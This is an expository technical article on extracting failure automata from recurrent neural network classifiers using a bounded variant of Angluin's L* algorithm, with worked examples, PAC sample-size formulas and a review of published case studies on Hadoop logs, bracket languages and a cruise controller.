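# Describing a neural network's failures with a learned automaton

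## Failures as a set of words

A sequence classifier is a program that takes a sequence of symbols and outputs yes or no. Engineers train neural networks to check whether system logs are normal, to detect whether stretches of DNA carry a certain signal, and to classify records of what users do on a website. Often people can also write down a rule that the outputs should obey. For example, a web shop must never let a customer buy an empty shopping cart. A trained network can break such a rule even if it never did so on its test data, and it rarely does so on only one input. The inputs on which it fails form a set, which is often infinite.

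A failure automaton is a machine with finitely many states that describes the set of words on which a network fails, exactly in some cases and approximately in others. A learning algorithm builds it by running the network on many inputs and recording the outputs, without using the network's weights. A person can then read the automaton as a diagram or a table. The method belongs to formal verification, which checks systems against precisely stated requirements, and it takes its vocabulary from formal language theory.

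### Words, languages and networks

An alphabet, written Σ, is a finite set of symbols. A word is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, including the empty word, which has no symbols. Σ* is the set of all words over Σ, and a language is any subset of Σ*. A language in this sense needs no grammar or meaning. For example, the words of even length form a language, and so do the words for which a particular network outputs yes.

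Most of the networks in this line of work are recurrent neural networks, which read a word one symbol at a time and update a vector of numbers after each symbol. When the word ends, a last layer turns the vector into a score, and a cut-off turns the score into yes or no. The words that get a yes form a set C. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat a network as a language C ⊆ Σ* inside a black box.

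The cut-off is part of what defines C. In a case study in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020), the network estimates the probability of a log from Hadoop, a system that stores files across many machines, and the log counts as normal if the estimate exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁷. Moving that threshold far enough turns C into a different language, even though the network's weights stay the same. Two networks with completely different internals may also have the same C, and no experiment of the kind described here could tell them apart.

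### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is about the simplest device that can describe an infinite language. It has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol of the alphabet. The DFA begins in the start state and reads a word one symbol at a time, following the transitions, with the current state as its only memory. It accepts the word if the final state is accepting and rejects it otherwise.

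A language is regular if some DFA accepts all of its words and no others. Many languages are not regular. One example is the set of words that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. If a DFA with k states accepted exactly these words, then two of the k + 1 words a, aa, aaa and so on would have to end in the same state, because there are more words than states. Say these two words have i and j a's, where i and j differ. Since both end in the same state, adding i b's to each gives the same result. The DFA accepts i a's followed by i b's, so it also accepts j a's followed by i b's, which is not in the language.

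This limit matters because recurrent networks are in general more expressive than DFAs. The language C may not be regular, and the set of words the network gets wrong may not be either. If that set is not regular, a DFA can only approximate it.

### From a requirement to a failure set

A requirement is a language P, the set of words the network is allowed to accept. The network meets the requirement if C ⊆ P, where C is the set of words it accepts. The failure set is C ∖ P, the words the network accepts that are not in P.

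The inclusion C ⊆ P holds exactly when C ∖ P is empty, so we can check it by testing whether a single language has any members. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) describes this as the standard approach to inclusion. The emptiness test is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the inclusion holds. A failure automaton is for someone who has reason to think C ∖ P is not empty and wants to know which words it contains.

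A word is a failure if the network accepts it but the requirement P does not. Checking this only takes running the network and evaluating P on the word, so P does not have to be written as an automaton or a logical formula. In a study of human DNA, Mayr and colleagues wrote P as a short Python program that checks whether T and A together outnumber C and G at six fixed positions in a 50-letter sequence. They could also have used another neural network as P.

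Now take the alphabet {a, b} and a requirement that forbids two b's in a row, so that P is the set of words that do not contain "bb". Suppose a network has learned this rule badly. It accepts every word of P, as it should, but it also accepts every word that contains "bb" and ends in a. The only words it rejects are those that contain "bb" and end in b. (One can imagine that it lets a final a outweigh everything earlier, but that is a story about the cause, and the set of failures does not depend on it.) The failure set is then

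C ∖ P = the words that contain "bb" and end in a.

The shortest failure is bba. The failures of length four are abba, bbaa and bbba. A DFA with four states and start state q0 accepts exactly the failures.

| State | The word so far | Next state on a | Next state on b | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | no "bb"; empty or ends in a | q0 | q1 | no |
| q1 | no "bb"; ends in b | q0 | q2 | no |
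| q2 | contains "bb"; ends in b | q3 | q2 | no |
| q3 | contains "bb"; ends in a | q3 | q2 | yes |

In the table, the first a of abba leaves the machine in q0, the first b takes it to q1, the second b to q2, and the final a to q3, which is accepting, so abba is a failure. The word abab only moves the machine between q0 and q1, so it never reaches q3. The word abbab reaches q3 after its fourth symbol but returns to q2 on the last one, so the DFA rejects it. This word violates the requirement, but the network also rejects it, so it is not a failure.

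Any DFA for this language needs at least four states, because for any two of the states q0, q1, q2 and q3, some continuation leads to acceptance from one but not the other. Only q3 is accepting, so the empty continuation separates it from the rest. The continuation *a* leads to acceptance from q2 but not from q0 or q1, and *ba* leads to acceptance from q1 but not from q0.

### Other directions, other failures

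A network can also fail by rejecting a word it should accept. If P is instead the set of words the network must accept, the inclusion reverses to P ⊆ C, and the failures are the words in P but not in C.

The word bba shows that C ⊆ P and P ⊆ C are separate questions. The network accepts bba and P does not contain it, so it refutes C ⊆ P. It has no bearing on P ⊆ C, which only concerns words in P. The example network satisfies P ⊆ C, so somebody who checked only that inclusion would have wrongly reported that the network was sound. Checking only C ⊆ P can also mislead, because a network that rejects every word satisfies it but is useless.

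The published work seems to contain such a reversal. One Hadoop requirement concerns message types 4 and 21. In the 2020 paper, Mayr and colleagues require that every log the classifier calls normal contain at most five messages of these two types combined, which is C ⊆ P. The 2021 paper by Mayr and colleagues instead requires the classifier to call every log that meets this condition normal, which is P ⊆ C. This later wording conflicts with another requirement in the same paper, that the classifier call a log anomalous if it contains a message type that never occurs in the normal training logs. Type 6 is such a type, so the classifier would have to call the log 4, 21, 6 both normal and anomalous. The earlier wording avoids the conflict, since C ⊆ P never forces the network to accept a log, and it is probably what was meant.

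One can also compare two networks directly, without a requirement. If they accept the languages C₁ and C₂, they disagree on the words in the symmetric difference C₁ ⊕ C₂, those that exactly one of them accepts. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on Tomita's fifth grammar, a small regular language over two symbols that is a standard test case, and a second network on part of that language. Both passed a check that they accepted nothing outside the grammar. The check for disagreement nevertheless produced a nonempty automaton, and further inspection showed that one network rejected the empty word. The two inclusion checks could not have revealed this rejection, because they could detect only words that a network accepts and should not.

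Each of these sets combines C with other languages using "and", "or" and "not". The same method works for all of them, because a machine can decide whether a word belongs to the set by checking the word against each language and combining the answers. The basic case is C ∖ P, and "failure set" refers to it unless stated otherwise.

### Why not just list the counterexamples?

Failures are often easy to find. The example network fails on 513,342 of the 1,048,576 words of length 20 over {a, b}, so trying words at random quickly produces many counterexamples. Failures are harder to find in real networks, but the first one still tends to appear long before the automaton is complete. In one configuration of the Hadoop study, where the requirement was that no log with a suspicious message type pass as normal, Mayr and colleagues report a first counterexample after about 5.6 seconds, while the complete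 run took 555 seconds on average. They point out that one could stop at the first counterexample if only a verdict were needed. The remaining nine minutes or so are worthwhile only if the automaton provides more than that verdict.

Describing failures as a set of words provides generality. Software engineers had earlier found this lacking in the error traces that verification tools print when a program violates an assertion. In *Learning the Language of Software Errors*, Chockler, Kesseli and colleagues (2020) complain that these traces are frequently too long and low-level to understand, and that each shows only one scenario, which is often not enough to lead a programmer to the root of the problem. For a network whose inputs are a few dozen symbols long, length is less of a concern, but the complaint about single scenarios still applies in full.

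A longer list does not necessarily help, because a pattern can hold for every failure and still be wrong as a description of the failure set. In the example, every word that contains "bb" and ends in a must also contain "bba", since an a has to follow the run of b's. Somebody who studies the list might well conclude that the network accepts every word containing "bba". This is wrong, since the network correctly rejects bbab, but more counterexamples would not reveal the mistake because they all contain "bba".

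A list of failures does not show where the failures stop. An automaton classifies every word, including words that are not failures; the table above, for example, puts bbab in q2, which is not accepting. A person could collect correctly rejected words too and compare them with the failures by hand. The learning algorithm does much the same thing systematically, and it produces a definite claim that one can test, and possibly refute, on new words.

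The table is also much smaller than a list of failures. Its four rows cover failures of every length, while the list for length 20 alone has half a million entries. The table can be this small only if the failures have some regularity that a small machine can express. The failures here have it by construction, but nobody knows in advance whether a trained network's failures do.

### Where the idea came from

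Dana Angluin proposed the learning algorithm, L*, in 1987, long before it was used on neural networks. It infers an unknown regular language from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a given word belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. L* has since had many applications, including the design and verification of systems (Fisman, *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*).

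*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) considers a tester who must run acceptance tests for a buyer without seeing the system's design. The tester has an automaton for the forbidden behaviours, knows the system's alphabet and an upper bound on its number of states, and can reset it. In the most efficient of the paper's strategies, Angluin's algorithm produces a series of conjectured automata for the system. The tester intersects each one with the automaton of forbidden behaviours and tries any sequence found in the intersection on the real system. If the system carries it out, the tester has found an error. Otherwise, the tester uses the sequence to correct the conjecture. According to Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, the large majority of later applications check only the last conjecture, whereas in the original proposal the tester checks every one.

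Peled and colleagues prove that with an alphabet of p symbols, the number of steps needed for certainty grows at least in proportion to pⁿ⁻¹ in the worst case. The proof uses a machine that works like a combination lock and misbehaves only after one particular sequence of n − 1 symbols. A tester who hasn't tried that sequence cannot distinguish the machine from one without faults. The problem is even harder for a recurrent network, because one cannot assume that any finite n exists.

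Black-box checking learns a model of the system and uses the forbidden behaviours to search it. *Learning the Language of Error* (Chapman, Chockler and colleagues, 2015) instead learns the errors themselves, using L* to obtain a DFA of the scenarios in which a given error occurs in an ordinary program. In 2020 Mayr and colleagues applied a version of L* to neural networks, learning C ∖ P directly. They build no automaton for the network or the requirement, and they do not assume that either is a finite-state system. In exchange, they give up the exactness of the older setting. They test the proposed automaton on random words instead of asking whether it is correct, so the learned automaton is approximately correct with a stated confidence. The 2021 paper extended the approach from C ∖ P to the other combinations, including the comparison of two networks, and strengthened the probabilistic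 guarantees.

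## Learning the automaton by querying the network

Mayr and colleagues learn the failure set with Bounded-L*, a version of Angluin's L* that stops even when no finite automaton fits the target. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query is about a single word, and a program answers it by running the network and the requirement on that word. An equivalence query is about a proposed automaton. If the automaton is wrong, the answer must include a counterexample, which is a word on which the automaton and the target differ. Bounded-L* replaces the equivalence query with a test on randomly drawn words.

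### The observation table

The algorithm stores the answers to its membership queries in an observation table, whose rows and columns stand for words. The cell in row u and column v contains 1 if the word uv (u followed by v) is a failure, and 0 otherwise. Row u therefore shows which continuations turn u into a failure. If a correct automaton reaches the same state after two words, every continuation has the same result after both, so their rows must be equal. Conversely, the algorithm assumes that words with equal rows lead to the same state until it finds a continuation that gives different results after them.

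Words in the upper part of the table stand for states, and words in the lower part stand for transitions. The lower part contains every upper word extended by one symbol, unless the extended word is already in the upper part. At the start, the empty word λ is the only upper word and the only column label, so the lower part consists of the one-symbol words.

Before it can build an automaton, the algorithm has to make the table closed and consistent.

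- The table is closed if every lower row equals some upper row. If the row of a lower word u has no equal above, a transition leads to a state that the table does not have yet. The algorithm then moves u to the upper part and adds its one-symbol extensions below.
- The table is consistent if any two upper words u and w with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol σ is added to both. If uσ and wσ differ in some column v, then u and w cannot belong to the same state after all. The algorithm adds σv as a new column, which makes the rows of u and w different.

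Each distinct upper row then becomes a state of the DFA. The row of λ is the start state, and a state is accepting if its row has a 1 in column λ. On reading the symbol σ, the DFA moves from the state of u to the state whose row equals that of uσ. This state exists because the table is closed. If several upper strings u have the same row, they all give the same next state because the table is consistent.

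The algorithm then runs the equivalence test. If the test finds a counterexample, the algorithm adds that word and all its prefixes to the upper part of the table, adds their one-symbol extensions to the lower part, fills the new cells with membership queries, and repairs the table again. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks as a Method for Black Box* (Mayr, 2019) works through a run for the language of λ, ab, abab and so on. At first the words a and b have equal rows, although ab is in the language and bb is not. After the test returns the counterexample bb, the algorithm adds a column for b, which gives a and b different rows and so makes them separate states.

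### A run on the running example

The failures in the running example are the words over {a, b} that contain "bb" and end in a. The first table covers only λ, a and b. None of them is a failure, so all three cells contain 0. The table is closed and consistent, and the first automaton has a single, non-accepting state. It accepts no words, so it describes a network that never fails.

Suppose the equivalence test now draws *bba*, which is a failure. The upper part grows to λ, *b*, *bb* and *bba*, and the lower part becomes *a*, *ba*, *bbb*, *bbaa* and *bbab*. The words λ, *b* and *bb* still all have 0 in column λ, so they count as one state. But appending *a* to *bb* gives the failure *bba*, while appending it to λ gives *a*, which is not a failure. The table is therefore inconsistent, so the algorithm adds the column *a*.

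This separates bb from λ and b, but λ and b still have equal rows. Appending b to each gives b and bb, which differ in the new column because b followed by a is not a failure but bb followed by a is. The algorithm therefore adds the column *ba*, which is b followed by the new column's label, a. The table is now complete.

| Part | Word | λ | a | ba | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | λ | 0 | 0 | 0 | q0 |
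| upper | b | 0 | 0 | 1 | q1 |
| upper | bb | 0 | 1 | 1 | q2 |
| upper | bba | 1 | 1 | 1 | q3 |
| lower | a | 0 | 0 | 0 | q0 |
| lower | ba | 0 | 0 | 0 | q0 |
| lower | bbb | 0 | 1 | 1 | q2 |
| lower | bbaa | 1 | 1 | 1 | q3 |
| lower | bbab | 0 | 1 | 1 | q2 |

Every lower row equals an upper row and the four upper rows all differ, so the table is closed and consistent. The lower part gives the transitions. For example, bbab has the same row as bb, so reading b in state q3 leads to q2. The result is the four-state DFA given earlier for this failure set, and the columns λ, *a* and *ba* are the continuations that showed at least four states are needed. A second equivalence test cannot find a disagreement, so the algorithm stops.

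The table has 27 cells, but many cells share a word with another cell, so filling the table takes only 19 runs of the network. The network fails on eight of the 19 words. The random test supplied one of these eight, and the algorithm constructed the other seven. Every 1 in the table marks a word that the network got wrong when it was run, so a nonempty result is conclusive.

Any failure the test drew would have led to the same outcome as bba, because its prefixes would pass through all four states and produce the same two inconsistencies. A longer failure makes the table larger, since every prefix becomes a row. A counterexample of 20 symbols adds 20 upper words, whereas bba added three.

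### How many words the equivalence test needs

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) proposed replacing the equivalence query with random sampling. She had in mind a human expert who could classify examples but was unlikely to judge a whole hypothesis correctly. The test draws words independently from a probability distribution D over all words, called the sampling distribution, and compares the automaton's answer on each word with the true one. If the answers agree on every word in the sample, the automaton passes. Otherwise, a word on which they disagree serves as the counterexample.

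The sample has to be large enough that a bad automaton is unlikely to pass. Let ε be the largest acceptable probability that the automaton is wrong on a word drawn from D. If the true probability is above ε, then r independent words all agree with probability less than (1 − ε)ʳ, which is at most e^(−εr). A single test could simply require this to be no more than δ, the risk that the user is prepared to take. But the algorithm may run many tests, and each one gives a bad automaton another chance to pass. Angluin therefore allows the test in round i a risk of only δ/2ⁱ. These risks add up to at most δ however many rounds there are, because δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. Setting e^(−εr) equal to δ/2ⁱ and solving for r gives the sample size in round i, rounded up to a whole number:

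rᵢ = (1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln δ)

With ε = δ = 0.01 this is 530 words in round 1, 600 in round 2 and 669 in round 3. Each further round adds about 69 words. Confidence is cheap here and accuracy is expensive: reducing δ to 0.001 adds about 230 words to every round, while reducing ε to 0.001 multiplies every sample by ten. (Some authors write the formula differently. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, use δ for the confidence itself, so 1 − δ appears where δ stands above.)

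An automaton that passes is probably approximately correct (PAC). With confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability that it differs from the failure set on a word drawn from D is at most ε.

### Rare failures and the choice of D

Bounded-L* is no better than random testing at finding the first failure. The initial table covers only λ and the one-symbol words, and if none of these is a failure, the algorithm draws random words from D. Suppose failures have a probability of 1 in 1,000 under D. Then 530 random words contain no failure about 59% of the time, and the run ends with an automaton that accepts nothing. This result still meets the guarantee, because the automaton is wrong on only 0.1% of words drawn from D and the user allowed up to 1%.

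Angluin shows that if the target language contains only one unknown binary word of length n, any method that must identify it exactly needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, even if it can use both membership and equivalence queries. For n = 20, this is 1,048,575 queries. Her argument uses an opponent who does not choose the word in advance and answers each query so that it rules out only one candidate. A PAC learner avoids the bound only because it may return the wrong word when the right one is improbable enough.

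The same thing seems to have happened in an experiment by Mayr and colleagues. They trained a network to recognise correctly nested round and square brackets, and it classified 99.646% of the validation words correctly. They checked whether it accepted anything outside the grammar, with ε = δ = 0.005. The slowest of five runs took 122 seconds, and the reported average implies that the other four took about 0.03 seconds together. That is barely enough time for each run to draw one sample, find nothing and return an empty automaton, so four of the five runs appear to have missed failures that the fifth found. The empty answers were still within the guarantee, at least on the validation data, because the network's error rate of 0.354% was below the permitted 0.5%.

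D determines what counts as rare. In the running example, if D draws words of length 20 uniformly, almost half of them are failures. If D instead imitates a system in which two b's almost never occur in a row, it will almost never draw a failure, although the network is the same. A distribution close to real use makes ε an estimate of how often the description will be wrong in practice. But it may be the wrong choice for finding failures that an attacker could exploit.

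Chen and colleagues met this problem in ordinary programs. If a branch executes only when two random 64-bit integers are both zero, uniformly random inputs reach it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. To make such rare paths much more likely to be tested, they replaced the uniform sampler with a concolic tester, a tool that follows the path a program takes on some input, reverses one of the decisions along that path, and solves for an input that takes the new path. The tester's successive paths are not independent, so they restarted it after every batch and treated the whole batch as one draw. In their guarantee, ε therefore bounds the probability that a *batch* contains a disagreement. The technique requires access to the program's branches, which is unavailable when a network is treated as a black box. For a network, the user has to build knowledge about likely trouble into D by hand or use an equivalence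 test that searches more deliberately.

### The limit on states

If the failure set is regular, L* eventually stops, because each counterexample adds at least one state to the automaton, and the automaton never has more states than the smallest correct DFA. If the failure set is not regular, no DFA is correct, and the equivalence test may keep finding counterexamples forever.

Bounded-L* therefore takes a limit n on the number of states. After each test, the algorithm stops if the automaton has passed or has at least n states. It then returns the automaton, the result of the last test and, if the automaton failed, the counterexample. The earlier version in Mayr's thesis also limits the length of the words in membership queries.

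The returned automaton can have more than n states, because the algorithm checks the limit only after building the automaton, and one counterexample can add several states at once. In the running example, the counterexample bba took the automaton from one state to four. Mayr ran the algorithm 20 times with a limit of 10 on a badly trained network, which disagreed with the automaton behind its training data on 43% of test words. Every run hit the limit, and the final automata had between 11 and 13 states. The runs produced six different automata, because each run drew different random words and so received different counterexamples. This matters when reading a learned automaton closely, since another run on the same network might have produced a different one.

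When learning stops at the limit, the automaton has failed its last test, so the original PAC guarantee does not apply. Mayr and colleagues prove a weaker bound that depends on the number of disagreements in the last sample. With ε = δ = 0.01, a single disagreement raises the bound on the error from 1% to about 2.2%. These bounds can be pessimistic. In their 20 runs with ε = 0.05, every automaton failed its test, but the measured disagreement between automaton and network was still below 0.05.

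### Why the requirement can be almost anything

Both the table and the equivalence test apply the requirement P to one word at a time. To check whether a word is forbidden, Mayr and colleagues evaluate P on it and reverse the answer, so they never compute the complement of P, the set of all forbidden words.

P therefore does not have to be regular. For example, no DFA can express the requirement that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket, since a DFA cannot count arbitrarily many open brackets, but a program with one counter can check any given word. The failure set C ∖ P may then be non-regular too, in which case the learned automaton only approximates it. But if a network has learned the bracket rule perfectly, C ∖ P is empty and a DFA with one state describes it exactly, even though neither C nor P is regular.

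### Learning the failures or learning the network first

A more obvious way to look for failures is to apply Bounded-L* to the network's own language C, obtain an automaton H that approximates C, and then compute which words H accepts outside P. Mayr and colleagues call this post-learning verification; a shorter name is "model-first". The direct approach is to learn C ∖ P itself.

On the running example, the two routes produce nearly the same automaton. The smallest DFA for C has the same four states and transitions as the failure automaton, but it accepts in q0, q1 and q3. Removing the words without "bb" leaves q3 as the only accepting state. In general, the two routes also have the same PAC guarantee. If H and C disagree on at most a fraction ε of the words drawn from D, then so do H ∖ P and C ∖ P, because removing P from both adds no disagreements.

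The two routes differ in how reliable a reported failure is. The model-first route reports a word that *H* accepts outside *P*, but the network may well reject that word, so somebody has to run the network to check. This route also needs an algorithm that can compare *H* with *P*, and no algorithm can decide for every context-free grammar whether it covers a given regular language. Special methods exist for some grammars, including those of simple bracket languages, but the usual tools for finite automata are not enough. The direct route avoids the comparison but gives only a statistical answer.

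#### Brackets

Mayr and colleagues compared the running times on a network trained to recognize Dyck-1, the language of correctly nested round brackets, with an added neutral symbol c that may appear anywhere. They trained the network on 500,000 words of up to 20 symbols, and it made no mistakes on another 50,000. They then checked it against three requirements: the bracket grammar itself, a very restricted regular language, and the language of m opening brackets followed by n closing ones with m < n. A network that has learned Dyck-1 is bound to violate the last two. The table gives mean times in seconds over five runs, with δ = 0.005.

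| ε | Learning the whole network | Failures against the grammar | Failures against the regular language | Failures against m < n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.07 | 0.006 | 5.76 | 0.30 |
| 0.0005 | 6.00 | 0.067 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
| 0.00005 | 10.0 | 0.75 | 6.55 | 4.78 |

The direct route was usually faster, even though the first column excludes the time for comparing the finished model with a requirement. The largest differences are in the grammar column, where the direct route found no failures. Those runs did little more than test an empty automaton on random words, so they mainly show that random testing is quick. For the regular requirement, the direct route was slower in two of the three settings, but it found a first failure in less than a second on average in every setting.

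#### The cruise controller

In another study by Mayr and colleagues, the two routes gave opposite answers. They trained a network on 200,000 random action sequences, labelled by whether a model of a car's cruise controller permits them. The network classified 99.91% of 16,000 test sequences correctly. The requirement they checked was that a brake action may occur only after an accelerator action, with no other brake action in between.

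Every direct run returned an empty automaton. With δ = 0.01 the runs took 0.004 seconds on average at ε = 0.01 and about half a second at ε = 0.0001. (The reported sample for the coarsest setting is 669 words, which is the formula's value for round 3. An empty automaton that passes its first test should need only 530, so the implementation may count rounds differently.)

The model-first route had a time limit of 200 seconds. At ε = 0.01, four of five runs finished, and three of the resulting automata broke the requirement. At ε = 0.001, three runs finished, and two automata broke it. At ε = 0.0001, no run finished. So five automata indicated that the network was unsafe, but the network rejected every counterexample the model checker derived from them. Mayr and colleagues then generated 2 million sequences for each of the five automata and found none that was a failure according to the automaton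 and that the network accepted.

This does not prove that the network meets the requirement, since a rare enough failure might not appear in 10 million sequences either. It does show how misleading a learned automaton can be, because the network had learned to reject the forbidden sequences and the errors were in the automata.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model-first route, however. All seven automata it produced had exceeded the limit on states, so none came with the guarantee the user had asked for. The weaker bounds on their error averaged about 7% at ε = 0.01 and 23% at ε = 0.001, and false failures are unsurprising in such rough models. Chen and colleagues also have a better version of the route, which uses each false failure to correct the automaton, as in black-box checking. The cruise-controller study did not use this correction, which might have removed many of the false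 failures but would have taken more rounds.

#### Where the direct route is slower

Learning the failures directly does not always save time. Mayr and colleagues also trained a network on sequences from a model of a web shop. They deliberately included sequences that broke two requirements: a customer must not buy an empty cart, and must not click the buy button twice in a row. Learning the failures took between 4 and 54 times as long on average as learning the whole network. For the empty cart, the first real failure still appeared within 4 seconds on average. For the double click, it took between 37 and 81 seconds, longer than the 8 to 36 seconds needed to learn the whole network.

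A likely reason is that a failure automaton sometimes has to track both the network's behavior and the requirement's current state. If a DFA with k states describes the network and one with m states describes the requirement, the failures can need up to k × m states. The direct route therefore helps most when the network is complicated and its failures are few or simple. This seems to have been the case in the study of human DNA, where Bounded-L* could not extract an automaton from the network in reasonable time but did check the requirement directly.

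### Asking fewer questions

Each membership query runs the network once, and for a large network or a large alphabet these runs account for most of the computation. Every new state adds a row for each symbol of the alphabet, even if most symbols make no sense at that point. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) reduces the number of unnecessary queries for systems in which errors are permanent. In many network protocols, for example, every message sent after the connection closes only produces another error. The paper's algorithms are variants of L#, a more recent relative of L*, and learn machines that give an output after every input symbol. The algorithms enter a word symbol by symbol and stop at the first error, because the rest of the word cannot reveal anything new.

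They save more if the user supplies a reference, a DFA for the words that do not lead to errors. A reference is sound if every word it rejects leads to an error. It is complete if it also rejects every word that leads to an error. With a sound reference, the algorithm can stop just before the error and skip many words.

The largest system tested was a lithography machine component whose model has 115 states. With a sound and complete reference, the algorithm learned the model using an average of 8,368 input symbols, including those used for testing. Ordinary L# found only 27 states before reaching the limit of one million symbols, and the version that only stops at errors found 73. But Kruger and colleagues extracted the reference from the known model, and they acknowledge that obtaining one for such a system is unrealistic in practice. For TLS, a protocol that secures internet connections,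 they wrote sound but incomplete references by hand from the public specification. These also helped on every model, but by less.

The savings occur in practice but hardly change the worst-case bounds. The bound on the number of queries has the same form as before, with a term proportional to kn², where n is the number of states and k is the number of input symbols. A sound and complete reference with o states does reduce the maximum number of equivalence queries, from n − 1 to n − o.

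A wrong reference can cause the learner to return a wrong model. When Kruger and colleagues redirected four transitions in correct TLS references, the algorithm that relies on the reference being sound returned a wrong model in 55.6% of runs. With references learned from 10,000 random traces, it was wrong in 87.1% of runs, and it never detected the problem. A more cautious algorithm, which uses the reference only as a hint, made no such errors, but it was usually no faster than learning without a reference.

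Kruger and colleagues did not test neural networks, and their main assumption, that every word extending a failure is also a failure, does not hold for many failure sets. In the running example, bba is a failure and bbab is not, so testing cannot stop at the first failure. Their idea of a reference carries over better, because the requirement can serve as the reference. A word that P allows cannot be a failure, whatever the network does with it. Eight of the 19 words in the observation table above contain no "bb", so evaluating the requirement first would have reduced the network runs from 19 to 11.

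## What a nonempty automaton proves

If Bounded-L* returns an automaton that accepts at least one word, the network violates the requirement. This is certain even though the equivalence test is only statistical and the automaton may be wrong about many words. Mayr and colleagues prove it in their 2021 paper, using only the way the algorithm chooses accepting states.

### From an accepting state to a real failure

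A DFA that accepts some word must have an accepting state. In Bounded-L*, every state stands for a row of the observation table, and a state is accepting only if its row has a 1 in column λ. Let u be an upper word with such a row. Column λ of that row holds the answer for u followed by the empty word, which is u itself. The algorithm writes a 1 there only after a membership query shows that the network accepts u and the requirement P does not. So u is a failure, C ∖ P is not empty, and C ⊆ P is false.

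This argument does not depend on ε, δ or the sampling distribution D. The equivalence test can add words to the table, but the answers in the table come from running the network. A badly chosen D or a tiny sample can make the automaton a poor description of the failures, but each accepting state still corresponds to at least one word on which the network fails.

The same reasoning applies to all the other cells. If row u has a 1 in column v, the word uv is a failure. Mayr and colleagues state this as a corollary, though in their 2020 paper they claimed it only for column λ. In the running example, the older corollary gives two witnesses, bba and bbaa. The newer one gives all eight failures in the table: bba, bbaa, bbba, bbaaa, bbaba, bbbba, bbaaba and bbabba.

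The automaton agrees with every cell of a closed and consistent table, so it accepts all of these witnesses. Reading the upper word u takes the automaton to the state for u's row. Every accepting state therefore has at least one real failure that ends in it. The guesswork is in the transitions, which rest on the assumption that words with equal rows belong to the same state.

Anyone can confirm that the network violates the requirement by running it on one witness and evaluating P, without trusting or understanding the learning algorithm. This is a good reason to store a few witnesses along with the automaton.

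*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) achieves the same kind of certainty with a different method. Its algorithm follows the idea of black-box checking and learns an automaton for the network's own language C. An accepting state then shows only that the network accepts some word, which may be legal, so the proof above does not apply. The algorithm instead reports a suspected failure only after confirming it on the network, which makes every reported counterexample certain. Its verdict "property satisfied" is only statistical.

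### Three claims of different strength

For a nonempty failure automaton, the proof establishes that failures exist and that the table entries are correct, so every word with a 1 in the table is a failure. It is only approximately true that every word the automaton accepts is a failure. It is fair to call the result a "certified counterexample language" if "certified" means that the language contains real counterexamples and that the table identifies some of them, but not every word in the language is certified.

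The difference can be extreme. Suppose the network in the running example makes its mistake only on words of up to 30 symbols, and correctly rejects every longer word that contains "bb". Suppose also that D draws only words of length 20. The algorithm then gets the same answers as before and returns the same four-state automaton. Every 1 in the table still marks a real failure. But there are only finitely many real failures, and the automaton also accepts infinitely many words of more than 30 symbols, none of which is a failure.

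This does not contradict the PAC guarantee. The automaton is wrong with probability zero on a word drawn from D, since words drawn from D never have more than 20 symbols. An automaton with a loop makes predictions about words of every length, but the guarantee covers only words that can be drawn from D.

### How many accepted words can be false

Let F be the failure set and H the set of words that the learned automaton accepts. Write D(X) for the probability that a word drawn from D lies in the set X. If the automaton passed its last test, then D(H ⊕ F) ≤ ε with confidence at least 1 − δ. The words in H ⊕ F are either false alarms, which the automaton accepts although they are not failures, or missed failures. This gives

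D(H ∖ F) + D(F ∖ H) ≤ ε.

In particular, D(H ∖ F) ≤ ε, which Mayr and colleagues state as part of their Proposition 3. With ε = 0.01, it is tempting to conclude that at most 1% of the accepted words are false alarms. But the 1% is a share of all words drawn from D, most of which the automaton may reject. A person who reads the automaton wants to know the share among the accepted words. Dividing by the probability of the relevant set gives

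- false alarms as a share of the accepted words: at most ε / D(H);
- missed failures as a share of all failures: at most ε / D(F).

Precision is therefore at least 1 − ε/D(H), and recall is at least 1 − ε/D(F).

One can estimate D(H) without the network by drawing words from D and counting how many the automaton accepts. For a simple D, one can instead calculate it by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. D(F) is unknown, but it differs from D(H) by at most ε, the permitted error. If D(H) is larger than ε, recall is worst when all of that error consists of missed failures. Then D(F) = D(H) + ε, so the automaton misses at most a share ε / (D(H) + ε) of the failures.

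The following bounds hold for ε = 0.01.

| Probability that the automaton accepts, D(H) | False alarms among accepted words | Missed failures among all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | at most 5% | at most 4.8% |
| 0.02 | at most 50% | at most 33% |
| 0.008 | no bound | no bound |

In the last row, ε/D(H) is 1.25, which rules nothing out because a share can't exceed 1. The automaton could be wrong about practically everything it accepts, which has a total probability of 0.008, and still have 0.002 of permitted error left for failures it misses. The witnesses in the table would still be real failures, but D might almost never draw them, in which case they contribute almost nothing to D(H).

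A smaller ε helps but requires a larger sample. To get the false alarms down to 5% when D(H) is 0.008, the user needs ε = 0.0004, which raises the first sample from 530 words to about 13,200 (with δ = 0.01). Since D(H) is unknown before the first run, the user may need a second run to choose ε sensibly.

The bounds can also change with how words are sampled, even if the automaton and the network stay the same. By default, Khmelnitsky and colleagues sample words by adding uniformly chosen symbols and stopping with a fixed probability p before each one, which gives an average length of 1/p − 1. In the running example, p = 0.1 gives words of nine symbols on average, and about 26% of them are failures. With p = 0.5, the average length is one symbol and only 2.3% are failures. The four-state automaton is exactly right in both cases, but with ε = 0.01 the guaranteed precision is 96% in the first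 and 56% in the second. These are worst-case figures, and running the network on a sample of accepted words will often show that the automaton's precision is much higher than guaranteed.

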